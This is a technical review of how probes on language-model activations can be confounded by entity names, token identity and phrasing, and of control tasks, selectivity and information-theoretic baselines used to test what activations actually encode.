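# Confounding of world-state variables with entity names, token identity and phrasing in language model probes

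## What a probe measures and how words can stand in for the world

A probe is a small predictor trained to read some property off a language model's internal numbers. Researchers feed the model a text, record the numbers it computes, and check whether a simple formula can turn them into, say, the latitude of a city named in the text. Probes are now a standard source of evidence about what language models represent, but they have a well-known weakness, which statisticians call confounding. A city's latitude is correlated with its name, the letters in the name, the words people tend to write near it, and sometimes the wording of the sentence. A probe that has picked up any of these can score well even if the model contains nothing like a map.

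*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a wave of studies between 2016 and 2019 that looked in activations for linguistic properties such as syntactic categories and sentence length. Later studies looked for properties of the world, where the conclusions are more ambitious and the confounds harder to see.

### From text to activations

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer name is split into several. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) ran a large list of places and historical figures through the tokenizer of Pythia, a family of open research models. The tokenizer split 97% of the names into more than one token, with a median of three. "Arequipa" might become something like "A", "requ"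 and "ipa".

The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that depends only on token identity, meaning which vocabulary item the token is. A series of layers updates this vector, each mixing in information from earlier tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. In Meta's Llama-2 models, each activation has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, depending on the model's size.

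Information flows only from left to right, so the last token of a name is the first position where the model can use the whole name. Researchers usually take the activation there. Before the first layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, that activation encodes only the identity of the last token ("ipa").

### Training and scoring a probe

The term comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who trained linear classifiers on each layer of a network while keeping the network itself untouched. For a numeric property the usual tool is ridge regression. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used it to predict coordinates and dates from Llama-2's activations. Stack the activations for *n* names as the rows of a matrix *A*, put the true values in *Y*, and solve for the weights *W*:

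$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y$$

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. To predict the latitude of a new place, the probe multiplies each number in the activation for that place by the matching weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose λ by leaving out one training item at a time and seeing which value best predicts the missing items. The penalty limits overfitting, but the probe still has thousands of weights per coordinate, which Gurnee and Tegmark concede could allow "substantial memorization".

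The score for a numeric property is R², the share of the target's variance that the probe explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here *y* is the true value, *ŷ* the prediction and *ȳ* the mean. A perfect probe scores 1, one that does only as well as guessing the mean scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. For a property with categories, such as true or false, the probe is a classifier and its score is accuracy, the fraction of items it gets right. Accuracy should be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common category, because if 90% of the statements are true, a probe can get 90% by calling every statement true.

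Researchers split the items in two, fit the probe on the training part and score it on the test part. This catches a probe that has only memorised its training items, provided the test items are new. As Barenholtz points out, the usual random split tests the probe on new items from familiar groups. With Lima in the training set, a test on Cusco largely measures whether the probe can recognise Peru, which is nearly enough to place the city on a world map. A predictor that was given each place's true country and always output that country's average position reached an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude.

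A raw probe score can't be interpreted without a comparison. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8, which could be high or low. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show for image models that a probe can reach a high R² even on a network with random weights, if the network has enough features. Low scores are also ambiguous. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that when a linear probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

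### Fixed attributes and states that the text sets

A world-state variable is a property of what a text is about, such as the latitude of Lima, rather than a property of the text itself, such as the number of letters in "Lima". The term covers two different things, which discussions of world models often conflate.

Lima's latitude is a fixed attribute of a named thing, and most texts that mention Lima never state it. The latitude a probe recovers must therefore come from what the model learned in training or from the labels the researcher gave the probe.

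In a story where someone moves a key from the red box to the blue one, the key's location is a state that only the text determines. The word "key" doesn't determine it, and the location may be different in the next story. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a purer version, with seven numbered boxes whose contents change as the text describes objects being added, removed or moved.

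Whether a property is fixed or can change affects how experimenters can control for confounds. A name always goes with the same fixed attribute, since no true text puts Lima in the northern hemisphere. Researchers can hold names out of training, but they can't show the probe the same name with a different correct answer. They can do this with states, by writing stories in which every object sits in every box equally often, so that an object's name doesn't predict its box. The probe might still detect only which objects and boxes the text mentions, or mentions last, and not which object is in which box. Tang and colleagues therefore trained separate probes for whether the text mentions an object at all.

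Evidence about one kind of variable is also weak evidence about the other. For example, a model could store the locations of places accurately and still fail to track where a key is after it has been moved three times.

### Four routes to a good score

A probe experiment is confounded when some feature of the words correlates with the property in the dataset and the activations encode that feature. Regression puts weight on any information that lowers the error, whether it is about geography or spelling.

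Suppose a researcher trains a latitude probe on equal numbers of sentences about Hamburg (53.6), Lyon (45.8) and Lima (−12.0, where negative means south). One assistant wrote the Hamburg and Lyon sentences, beginning each with "I flew to", and another, who preferred "We travelled to", wrote the Lima sentences. The probe then gets a nearly perfect score on new sentences by the same assistants about the same cities. At least four explanations fit that score even if the model doesn't represent latitude, and a different test item would expose each one.

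| What the probe relies on | What it has picked up | Test item that exposes it | Likely prediction | True latitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised labels | One stored number for each name | "We travelled to Cusco" | About 29, the training average | −13.5 |
| Spelling | "-burg" goes with the far north | "We travelled to Johannesburg" | About 54 | −26.2 |
| Word company | "French", "euro" and "prefecture" go with 46 | "We travelled to Cayenne" (in French Guiana) | About 46 | 4.9 |
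| Phrasing | "I flew to" goes with the north | "I flew to Lima" | About 50 | −12.0 |

In the simplest case, the probe memorises labels. Different names give different activations, so a probe with thousands of weights can attach a separate number to each name, and it will look accurate as long as the test uses the same names. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the problem this way and mentions control tasks as a remedy. These tasks give each word a random label to test how well a probe can learn meaningless labels. A probe that has only memorised labels fails on Cusco because it has no number stored for that name.

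The spelling route is plausible because activations carry information about a word's letters, even though models receive tokens. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) tested 16 models with prompts that ask about the letters of a word. A predictor given only the word's length and which letters it contained got the first letter right 47.5% of the time. Probes on the activations did better in every model, and the best made no errors. Spelling also carries information about location. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) predicted the coordinates of places around the world from short letter sequences in their names, without a language model, and got an R² of 0.61.

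Word company is the set of words that tend to occur near a name. Barenholtz traces the idea to the linguist J. R. Firth, who wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". Places in one region share a language, a climate and a set of institutions, so the texts that mention them share vocabulary. Training a model to predict the next word therefore favours similar activations for these places, and a probe can predict location from that similarity alone. Static embeddings give each word one fixed vector based on its usual neighbours, so probing them can measure how much information about location word company carries.

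The Cayenne example can reveal only a crude version of this route. The city's name appears near words related to France, but a fuller record of the words around it would include "Guiana", "Suriname" and "Amazon", which would make the prediction about right. This makes co-occurrence with other words the hardest of the four routes to separate from knowledge of where a place is. Some researchers would say that past a certain point there is no difference between the two.

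A probe on the name's activation can pick up phrasing because the layers mix earlier words into that activation. In the example, the two assistants' phrasing habits reveal the answer. Garg found a similar problem in two published sets of true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger. The wording alone predicts the truth label with 97% accuracy in one set and 99% in the other.

Each test item in the table tests for only one route. A probe with more training cities could place Johannesburg correctly because its name appears near "Soweto" and "rand", and could place Cusco correctly because "Peru" and "Inca" also appear near "Lima" in text. Real probes can also use all four routes at once, with a little weight on each, in which case no single item produces a clear failure.

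Gurnee and Tegmark raise a further problem with their own method. Suppose the model's activations contain a separate yes-or-no feature for each country and nothing about where the countries lie. A linear probe can multiply each country's feature by that country's latitude and add up the results. The plotted predictions would look like a world map, even though the activations contained only country membership and the probe learned the geometry from its labels.

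### Decodable and used

A property is decodable if a probe can predict it from the model's activations on items the probe wasn't trained on. The model uses the property if changing the part of the activations that encodes it changes the output in the corresponding way. A property can be decodable without the model using it, as Gurnee and Tegmark note about their own probes.

A probe can decode information from directions that have little effect on the model's behaviour. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small models trained on sequences of balanced brackets, where the nesting depth of each bracket can be computed exactly. Probes could decode nesting depth, but removing the directions they used had almost no effect on the models' behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a milder version of this result for a probe that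 separates true from false statements. The internal features that best matched the probe's weights changed the model's behaviour only about a third as often as features chosen with the help of activation statistics.

Whether a model uses the information a probe reads is a separate question from whether the probe is confounded. A probe might read a spelling cue that the model uses heavily, or a real latitude that the model does not use.

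### Why the question matters for world models

Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn only superficial statistics or something more coherent that reflects the real world. They concluded that models learn the latter and have the "basic ingredients of a world model". The difference matters for unfamiliar questions, such as the distance between two towns that no text has ever compared. A system with an internal map can work out the distance, while one that has learned only which words appear near the towns' names should do worse where those associations are sparse or misleading.

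In 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the inference, though he had little doubt about the results. He argued that something inside a model can correlate with space without being a model of space: "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". Dallas and Austin both appear in sentences about Texas, and one doesn't need a large language model to discover that. He also pointed out that the published map places a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic.

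I read those misplaced cities as weaker evidence than the rest of his case.

When a model's activations leave it unclear whether a place is in Europe or America, a least-squares probe minimizes its expected squared error by predicting a point in between, which is in the ocean. The error may therefore come from the probe rather than the model. The computer scientist Ernie Davis, whom Marcus quotes, proposed a better test, which is to ask the model for the distance between a city the probe misplaces and one it places correctly. If the answer doesn't match the misplaced position, the model probably isn't using the supposed map.

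*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) takes the opposing view that internal representations drive part of what language models do, and that memorisation and table look-up cannot explain all of it. Yetman leaves open whether those representations concern the world or only features of text. For an internal state to count as a representation of something, the paper also requires much more than decodability. The state must carry information about the thing, the system must be able to exploit that information, doing so must enable robust behaviour, and the state must play a causal part in that behaviour. A probe score is evidence about only the first condition, and a confounded probe may have found information about a place's name rather than the place itself.

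## Memorised word identity: lexical splits, control tasks and selectivity

Memorisation was a problem in research on word meaning before anyone probed a large language model. *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (Levy, Remus and colleagues, 2015) examined classifiers that predict whether one word implies another, as "cat" implies "animal". The classifiers took as input a static embedding of each word, computed from Wikipedia.

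If most training pairs that end in "animal" are correct, a classifier can learn to answer yes whenever the second word is "animal", whatever the first word is. Levy and colleagues call this lexical memorisation. To measure it, they trained a classifier whose only input was a one-hot vector identifying the second word, which carries no information about either word's meaning. On BLESS, the largest of their five datasets (14,547 pairs), it reached an F1 of 0.960. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) Adding features that describe the words' usual neighbours left F1 at 0.960 on BLESS, but raised it by 0.07 to 0.16 on the other four datasets.

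### Splitting the vocabulary

Levy and colleagues responded with a lexical split. They divided the vocabulary at random into training words and test words, and kept only pairs with both words on the same side. This discards about half the data. On BLESS, the best classifier now reached 0.665.

The split stopped the classifiers from recognising individual words, but they still hadn't learned a relation between words. On four of the five datasets, a classifier that saw only the second word's embedding came within 0.05 of the best one. Levy and colleagues then recombined the words of correct pairs into false ones, such as (banana, animal). Across all configurations, the classifiers accepted these false pairs about 0.935 times as often as the true ones. They had learned which words look like categories. They can do this even for words absent from the training data, because category words tend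 to come just after "other" and just before "such", as in "animals such as cats".

The algebra explains why. A linear classifier trained on the two embeddings placed end to end compares a test pair (*x*, *y*) with a training pair (*x*ₛ, *y*ₛ) by computing

$$x \cdot x_s + y \cdot y_s$$

where each product measures the similarity of two words. The term *x* · *y* is missing, so nothing in the calculation depends on whether the two test words have anything to do with each other.

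The same problem affects place names. Even if Johannesburg is kept out of the training data, a probe can still learn from other names which labels usually go with "-burg".

Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016), in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, questioned whether the lexical split is the right test. They argued that in ordinary use a system has already seen one or both words in a new pair. How often a word has been a category is then useful information, and a random split lets the system use it. This is a good argument for evaluating a tool, but it carries much less weight for a probe, because the researcher already has the labels and wants to know what is in the activations.

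Their results also show that memorisation doesn't explain the whole drop in score. The lexical split cut their dataset from 70,679 pairs to 28,295, and the best embedding-based classifier's F1 fell from 0.746 to 0.637. A version of their own system that uses only the grammatical links between the two words in real sentences also fell, from 0.761 to 0.660. Shwartz and colleagues attribute that fall to over-generalisation. With a random split, the system learned specific patterns, such as "X is Y published" for magazines. With the lexical split, it learned only "X is Y", which also matches "chocolate is a big problem".

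Levy and colleagues had tuned their classifiers on a validation set that shared words with the training set. Shwartz and colleagues noticed that this rewards settings that favour memorisation, so they gave the validation set its own vocabulary. Likewise, the penalty λ in a ridge regression probe should be chosen on names that the probe hasn't been fitted to. Random and lexical splits both remained in use. *HyperLex* (Vulić, Gerz and colleagues, 2016), for example, provides both for its 2,616 rated word pairs.

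### Control tasks

A lexical split is meant to prevent memorisation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, instead proposed leaving the data unchanged and measuring how well the same probe can memorise.

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, where the probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 grammatical tags. To build the control task, they drew one random tag for each word type, which means each distinct word however often it occurs. They drew the tags in the proportions of the real ones, so that common tags stayed common. Every occurrence of a word then received that word's random tag, regardless of context. If "bank" drew "adverb", it counted as an adverb in "river bank" and in "bank on it". They trained an identical probe on the same activations with these new labels and subtracted:

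$$\text{Selectivity} = \text{Acc}_{\text{real}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{control}}$$

The random tags have no grammatical pattern, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising the tag assigned to it.

In the second example, dependency edge prediction, the probe points from each word to the word that governs it grammatically. The possible answers depend on the length of the sentence, so the control task needed a different construction. It randomly assigned each word type one of three fixed behaviours: pointing to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

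Hewitt and Liang ran both tasks on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The bilinear probe in the table is the linear probe's counterpart for pairs of words.

| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | Network, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
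| Part of speech | Network, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | Network, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On part of speech, the accuracies of the linear probe and the network probe differ by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 21 on the control task, a gap that real-task accuracy alone would not reveal. Even the linear probe gets 71% of the arbitrary tags right, so restricting a probe to be linear does not prevent memorisation. On dependency edges, the network probe predicts the arbitrary labels slightly more accurately than the real ones.

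Low selectivity shows that a probe could have relied on memorisation in the real task, but doesn't prove that it did. The probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence about grammar.

Regularisation, meaning any restriction that keeps a probe simple, helped only in some forms. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Penalising large weights also helped, especially for dependency edges, but only at certain penalty strengths. Training on fewer sentences helped with part of speech but badly hurt accuracy on dependency edges. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the probe's inputs during training, was the most popular method at the time but the least dependable. At a rate of 0.4, it lowered the one-layer network's selectivity on part of speech from 4.5 to 4.1 but raised the bilinear probe's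 from 6.6 to 16.7.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe tags parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%). Earlier studies had taken such gaps to mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better, but the probe is more selective on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe uses it as a shortcut to the tag. The reversal did not occur for dependency edges, where the bilinear probe was marginally more selective on the first layer (6.7 against 6.2).

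A probe on an untrained network that mixed ELMo's word vectors with random weights reached 96.3% accuracy on part of speech, almost as high as a probe on ELMo's second layer. Its selectivity was lower, at 20.6, so the probe on the second layer probably relied less on recognising words. The similar accuracy therefore doesn't show that the second layer had learned nothing about grammar.

### When every test name is new

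Hewitt and Liang note a ceiling on control accuracy, and for probes of named places and people it has an awkward consequence. Let *s* be the share of test items whose word type also occurs in the training data, and *c* the accuracy of guessing. A perfect memoriser gets all the familiar items right and guesses the rest:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{control}} \le s + (1 - s)\,c$$

In part-of-speech tagging, most test words also occur in training, so *s* is close to 1 and the control task can expose memorisation. Researchers probing for latitude or birth year normally put each name in only one part of the data. Then *s* is 0 and control accuracy can't rise above *c*, however much the probe can memorise, so selectivity becomes accuracy on the real task minus a constant.

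Suppose a probe sorts unfamiliar towns into five equally common regions, so guessing gives 20% accuracy. If the probe relies entirely on endings such as "-burg" and reaches 60%, its selectivity is 40 points, higher than any figure in the table above, even though it has learned only spelling. The 20% subtracted is the same for every layer and every kind of probe, so ranking them by selectivity gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

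*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) studies models that process time series rather than text. It draws a random control label separately for each token and notes that control accuracy therefore stays at chance "by construction". Across the first layer of one model, accuracy on three tasks rose by an average of 26.71 percentage points and selectivity by 26.70.

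Shuffled labels have the same limit. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trains a probe to classify the evidence available to a language model into one of three states, with accuracies between 69% and 91%. With shuffled labels, accuracy averaged 33.2%, and the paper concludes that the probe depends on meaningful labels. The result rules out some mistakes, such as test labels leaking into training. But a probe that relied on the wording of the evidence would also drop to a third, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and every property of the evidence, including its wording.

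Barez and colleagues define a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, but they don't require a word to keep the same label each time it appears. They say high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", but this doesn't follow when the test names are absent from the probe's training data.

The problem is slightly worse for numeric properties, because selectivity can exceed the probe's R² on the real task. When the labels are random, the probe's predictions for new names are unrelated to the correct values. If those predictions vary around the mean with variance *v*, and the labels have variance σ², the expected squared error is about σ² + *v*, so the control R² is about −*v*/σ², which is below zero. Selectivity subtracts this negative number from the real R², so a probe with an R² of 0.60 on real latitudes and −0.10 on random ones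 would have a selectivity of 0.70. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* defines selectivity for its numeric targets as a difference of this kind, so its figures could be inflated in the same way wherever the training and test data share no types.

Some researchers leave out the control task. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, probed for how many times a letter occurs in a word, kept every test word out of training, and argued that this already prevents memorisation. They are right, and they need no further control because letter count is itself a fact about spelling. A latitude probe with the same split would still need a test of whether it relies on the spelling of place names.

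Testing on names seen in training may still leave the control task uninformative. A researcher could train on some sentences about Lima and test on others, which would bring *s* back to 1. But Lima's latitude and the random number assigned to it in the control task are the same in every sentence. A probe that can identify the city can get both right, so selectivity may be close to zero even if the activations contain an accurate map.

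In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models for a word's lexeme, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"). Accuracy was between 80% and 100% in early layers, but selectivity was near zero at every depth. They conclude that surface correlations drive most of the early accuracy. The low selectivity is also expected from the control task's design, because "walked" nearly always has the same lexeme, just as it always has the same random label. Selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection, which covers features that many words share, such as tense and number.

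Selectivity is therefore hard to interpret for a fixed attribute of a name, however the researcher splits the data. It is better suited to properties that change with context, such as which box an object is in.

### Permuted coordinates for cities

In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) adapted control tasks to geography two years before the Llama-2 maps. They collected 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants, inserted the names into short sentences such as "He lives in X", and averaged the activations for each name over a model's last four layers. They trained a linear probe and a network with one hidden layer to predict latitude and longitude from these averages, using 80% of the cities, and tested both on the remaining 20%.

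For the control, they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, retrained the probe, and averaged the error over ten shuffles. Since an error in kilometres is harder to interpret than an accuracy, they replaced selectivity with the share of the control error that the real probe removes:

$$\text{Probe error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}$$

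A value of 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no improvement over shuffled coordinates. The comparison covers five language models and Word2Vec, a set of static embeddings. The table shows the results for cities, with average errors in kilometres.

| Source of vectors | Linear: real error | Linear: control error | Linear: reduction | Network: real error | Network: control error | Network: reduction |
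|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 3,447 | 6,870 | 0.498 | 2,612 | 7,825 | 0.666 |
| BERT base | 3,780 | 6,920 | 0.454 | 4,195 | 8,057 | 0.479 |
| BERT large | 3,077 | 6,911 | 0.555 | 3,315 | 7,997 | 0.585 |
| RoBERTa base | 4,148 | 6,894 | 0.398 | 4,278 | 8,007 | 0.466 |
| RoBERTa large | 3,686 | 6,903 | 0.466 | 3,876 | 8,029 | 0.517 |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 | 7,070 | 0.364 | 4,613 | 8,011 | 0.424 |

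The control errors are similar across models. For the linear probe, they all lie between 6,870 and 7,070 km, as the derivation above predicts when the test cities are new. The control mostly measures how far a city is from an uninformed guess, so we can't tell from it whether a probe relies on place or on spelling.

The formula also favours probes that overfit. On all five language models, the network made larger errors than the linear probe but had a higher error reduction. With BERT large, the network had an error of 3,315 km and an error reduction of 0.585, compared with 3,077 km and 0.555 for the linear probe. The network's error on the shuffled coordinates exceeded the linear probe's by an even wider margin, which raised its error reduction.

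The comparison with Word2Vec is more informative, because a static embedding contains nothing that a model works out from context. Only BERT large beat Word2Vec with the linear probe, and none of the language models did with the network. Liétard and colleagues concluded that the language models of 2021 didn't encode much more geography than Word2Vec. However, the models' training data differed. By the paper's figures, Word2Vec had learned from 150 billion words of news and BERT from about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. All five language models are also small and old by current standards, and within each family the larger one did better.

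In another test, a probe received the names of two countries and predicted whether they share a border. It was right between 81% and 87% of the time, and about half the time when the labels were shuffled. Levy and colleagues warned about this situation. Country names recur across pairs, so the probe could learn that one country has many neighbours and that an island country has none, without relating the two countries in a pair. Shuffling the labels of the pairs destroys that regularity too, so the control can't show whether the probe relied on it. A lexical split of the countries would at least stop the probe from using what it memorised about individual ones.

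### What control accuracy measures

According to Hewitt and Liang, only the probe can learn a control task, since no language model encodes random tags. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case where this assumption does not hold.

They kept GPT-2's weights fixed and trained a prefix, a set of up to 200 vectors inserted in front of the text, so that GPT-2 produced the label as its next token. This replaced the usual classifier on top of the model. They compared this method with a neural network probe and a linear probe, on both GPT-2 and a copy with random weights. In their data, always choosing the most common tag gets 12.58% accuracy on part of speech and 6.58% on the control task.

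| Probe | Part of speech, trained GPT-2 (%) | Part of speech, random weights (%) | Control task, trained GPT-2 (%) | Control task, random weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.28 | 13.14 | 74.48 | 7.66 |
| Network | 94.01 | 47.89 | 69.58 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 38.84 | 48.75 | 35.76 |

When the model's weights were random, the prefix learned almost nothing about parts of speech, which suggests that it can't learn the task by itself. By this standard check, it looks like the best of the three probes. But with the trained model, it got 74.48% on the control task, so its selectivity, the other standard check, was only 19.80, the lowest of the three.

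To find out why, Li and colleagues also ran the control task on the random weights. Control accuracy fell for all three probes, and for the prefix it fell almost to the level of always choosing the most common tag. The probes were the same, so control accuracy also depends on how easily a probe can distinguish words using the activations it receives. Hewitt and Liang's explanation of the difference between ELMo's layers already assumed that word identity is easier to read from one layer than from the other.

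The objection doesn't rule out memorisation by the prefix method. Li and colleagues suggest that noise in a random network may prevent a prefix from learning anything. If so, its score of 13.14% there is little guide to how well it could memorise with a trained model, where its 74.48% shows that it memorises very well. Control accuracy is still a sensible way to test whether memorisation could explain a particular score on a particular model. But it doesn't measure the probe alone, and it isn't a fair way to compare probes across models that differ in how readable their words are.

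### How long token identity stays readable

Li and Subramani measured how accurately linear probes could identify lexemes at each layer. Accuracy declined with depth in every family of English models, most steeply in models such as BERT that read a text in both directions. It declined less in larger models that read from left to right. In Turkish, accuracy fell from about 95% to 25%, while in Russian and Chinese it was still between 60% and 80% in the later layers. Some of the decline may come from the task's difficulty, since there are far more lexemes than inflections and rare lexemes caused most of the errors.

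Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, measured how well token identity can be recovered at each layer of recent models, including versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. They trained a linear map from each layer's activations back to the tokens' input embeddings. Tokens were easy to recover in the earliest layers and hardest to recover around the middle. They then became partly recoverable again before another decline near the output. Researchers therefore can't assume that a probe on a deeper layer is less confounded by token identity than one on a shallower layer.

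Wording can still matter even when such a probe scores low. Rizwan and colleagues also gave the models sets of three sentences, each with an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shared most of the original's words but meant something else. A model succeeded if the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. Failures occurred at every depth, most often in the middle layers, where token identity was also hardest to read. Models trained specifically to compare meanings almost never failed when the distractor changed a name, but often did when it changed only an attribute or a relation.

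Linear probes may also understate how much information about word identity remains in the activations. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, reconstructed ten-token texts from GPT-2's last-layer activations by searching for an input that would produce them. They recovered the exact text in 66.9% of cases, and in 97.5% when the search could consider more candidate tokens. Their method used the activations of the whole text, which a probe on a single name does not receive. Still, nearly all the words were recoverable from the last layer, so a flexible enough probe might also find them there.

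### Random labels for cues that recur

Control tasks work when the items given random labels occur in both the training and the test data. If names don't occur in both, something else may. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) apply this idea to position in a text.

One study had two models write out their reasoning on questions from 25 tasks and saved the activation at each token. It then copied each activation into a run where the model had to answer the same question directly, and recorded whether the answer was correct. A linear probe trained to predict this outcome from the activation had an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. But activations from early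 in the reasoning lead to correct answers more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting each activation's position in the reasoning.

Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for position. In the first, all activations at a given position share one random label. The test questions are new but use the same positions, so a probe that can decode position will succeed. Probes trained on these labels reached an AUROC of about 0.61 for Llama and 0.60 for Qwen, leaving selectivities of 0.22 and 0.20. In the second, they shuffled the real outcomes among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link to the question. Selectivity against this control averaged 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen, and was positive for all 50 probes. On average, position therefore explains only part of the result. The exception was Qwen on a task about judging causes,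 where selectivity was −0.02 against the first control and 0.04 against the second.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a related design for small models that track a changing state. It assigns each input the full sequence of correct labels from another input, so the labels keep a realistic order but no longer match the text. On a task with nested brackets, the control probes scored between 24.15% and 24.32%, about the same as predicting from position alone (24.23%), while the real probes reached 100%.

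The same approach would work for place names. All names that end in the same token could share one random latitude and be split between the training and test data. A probe could then succeed only by reading the final token, and its R² would measure how well that cue carries over to new names. Each country or language could instead have its own random latitude, although holding out whole countries tests reliance on the country more directly.

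Such a control would show that a cue is available to the latitude probe, but not that the probe uses it, and it would cover only the cues the researcher thought to test. Conditional probing does not use random labels. It measures how much adding the activations improves a prediction based on the words.

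## Measuring what activations add beyond the words

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that activations can't contain more information about a property than the text does, because a model computes its activations from the text. If that is right, no experiment can rule out the words as the explanation for a probe's result by showing that the activations contain more information. Showing that activations contain information about a city's latitude would not be a finding either, because the string "Lima" contains that information too.

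### The data-processing inequality

The argument relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Uncertainty here means entropy, written *H* and counted in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a target *T* and an activation *R*,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

The data-processing inequality says that for any input *X* and any function *f*,

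$$I(T; f(X)) \le I(T; X)$$

A language model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain more information about any property than the text does. Pimentel and colleagues add that two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activations, so in principle one could recover the sentence from its activations. The text and its activations then contain the same amount of information about every property.

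Mutual information is defined using the true probability of every answer given every input. A reader who knew all those probabilities would know where Lima is, so the name "Lima" counts as information about latitude even though no latitude appears in the text.

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline, so they proposed control functions. A control task changes the labels, whereas a control function *c* replaces the activation with something poorer. In their experiments, it discards the context and keeps only a fixed vector for the word. They call the difference the gain:

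$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

To estimate each entropy, they trained 50 probes, chose the best on validation data and took its average loss on the test data. A probe's expected loss is never lower than the remaining uncertainty, so they recommend using the best-performing probe available, however complex, contrary to the usual advice to keep probes simple.

They measured the gain for part of speech in eleven languages, using multilingual BERT. One control function returned a static fastText embedding, and the other returned a vector that only identifies the word. The table shows the gain in bits for four of the languages.

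| Language | Uncertainty with no input | Left after BERT | Left after fastText | Left after word identity | Gain over fastText | Gain over word identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Basque | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.80 | −0.06 | 0.44 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.52 |

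The estimated gain over fastText was positive in only five of the eleven languages. The true gain can't be negative, by the data-processing inequality, and Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set.

The results for the two control functions also contradict the inequality. A fastText vector depends only on the word, so it can't contain more information than the word's identity. Yet it left much less uncertainty than an arbitrary identity vector in all eleven languages. FastText learns its vectors from large amounts of text and builds them partly from pieces of words, so a probe can generalise to words missing from its training data, which it can't do with arbitrary identity vectors.

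These figures therefore measure how much a certain kind of predictor can learn to extract from a limited number of labelled examples, which is not the same as mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and suggest that future work define "ease of extraction" more rigorously.

### Usable information

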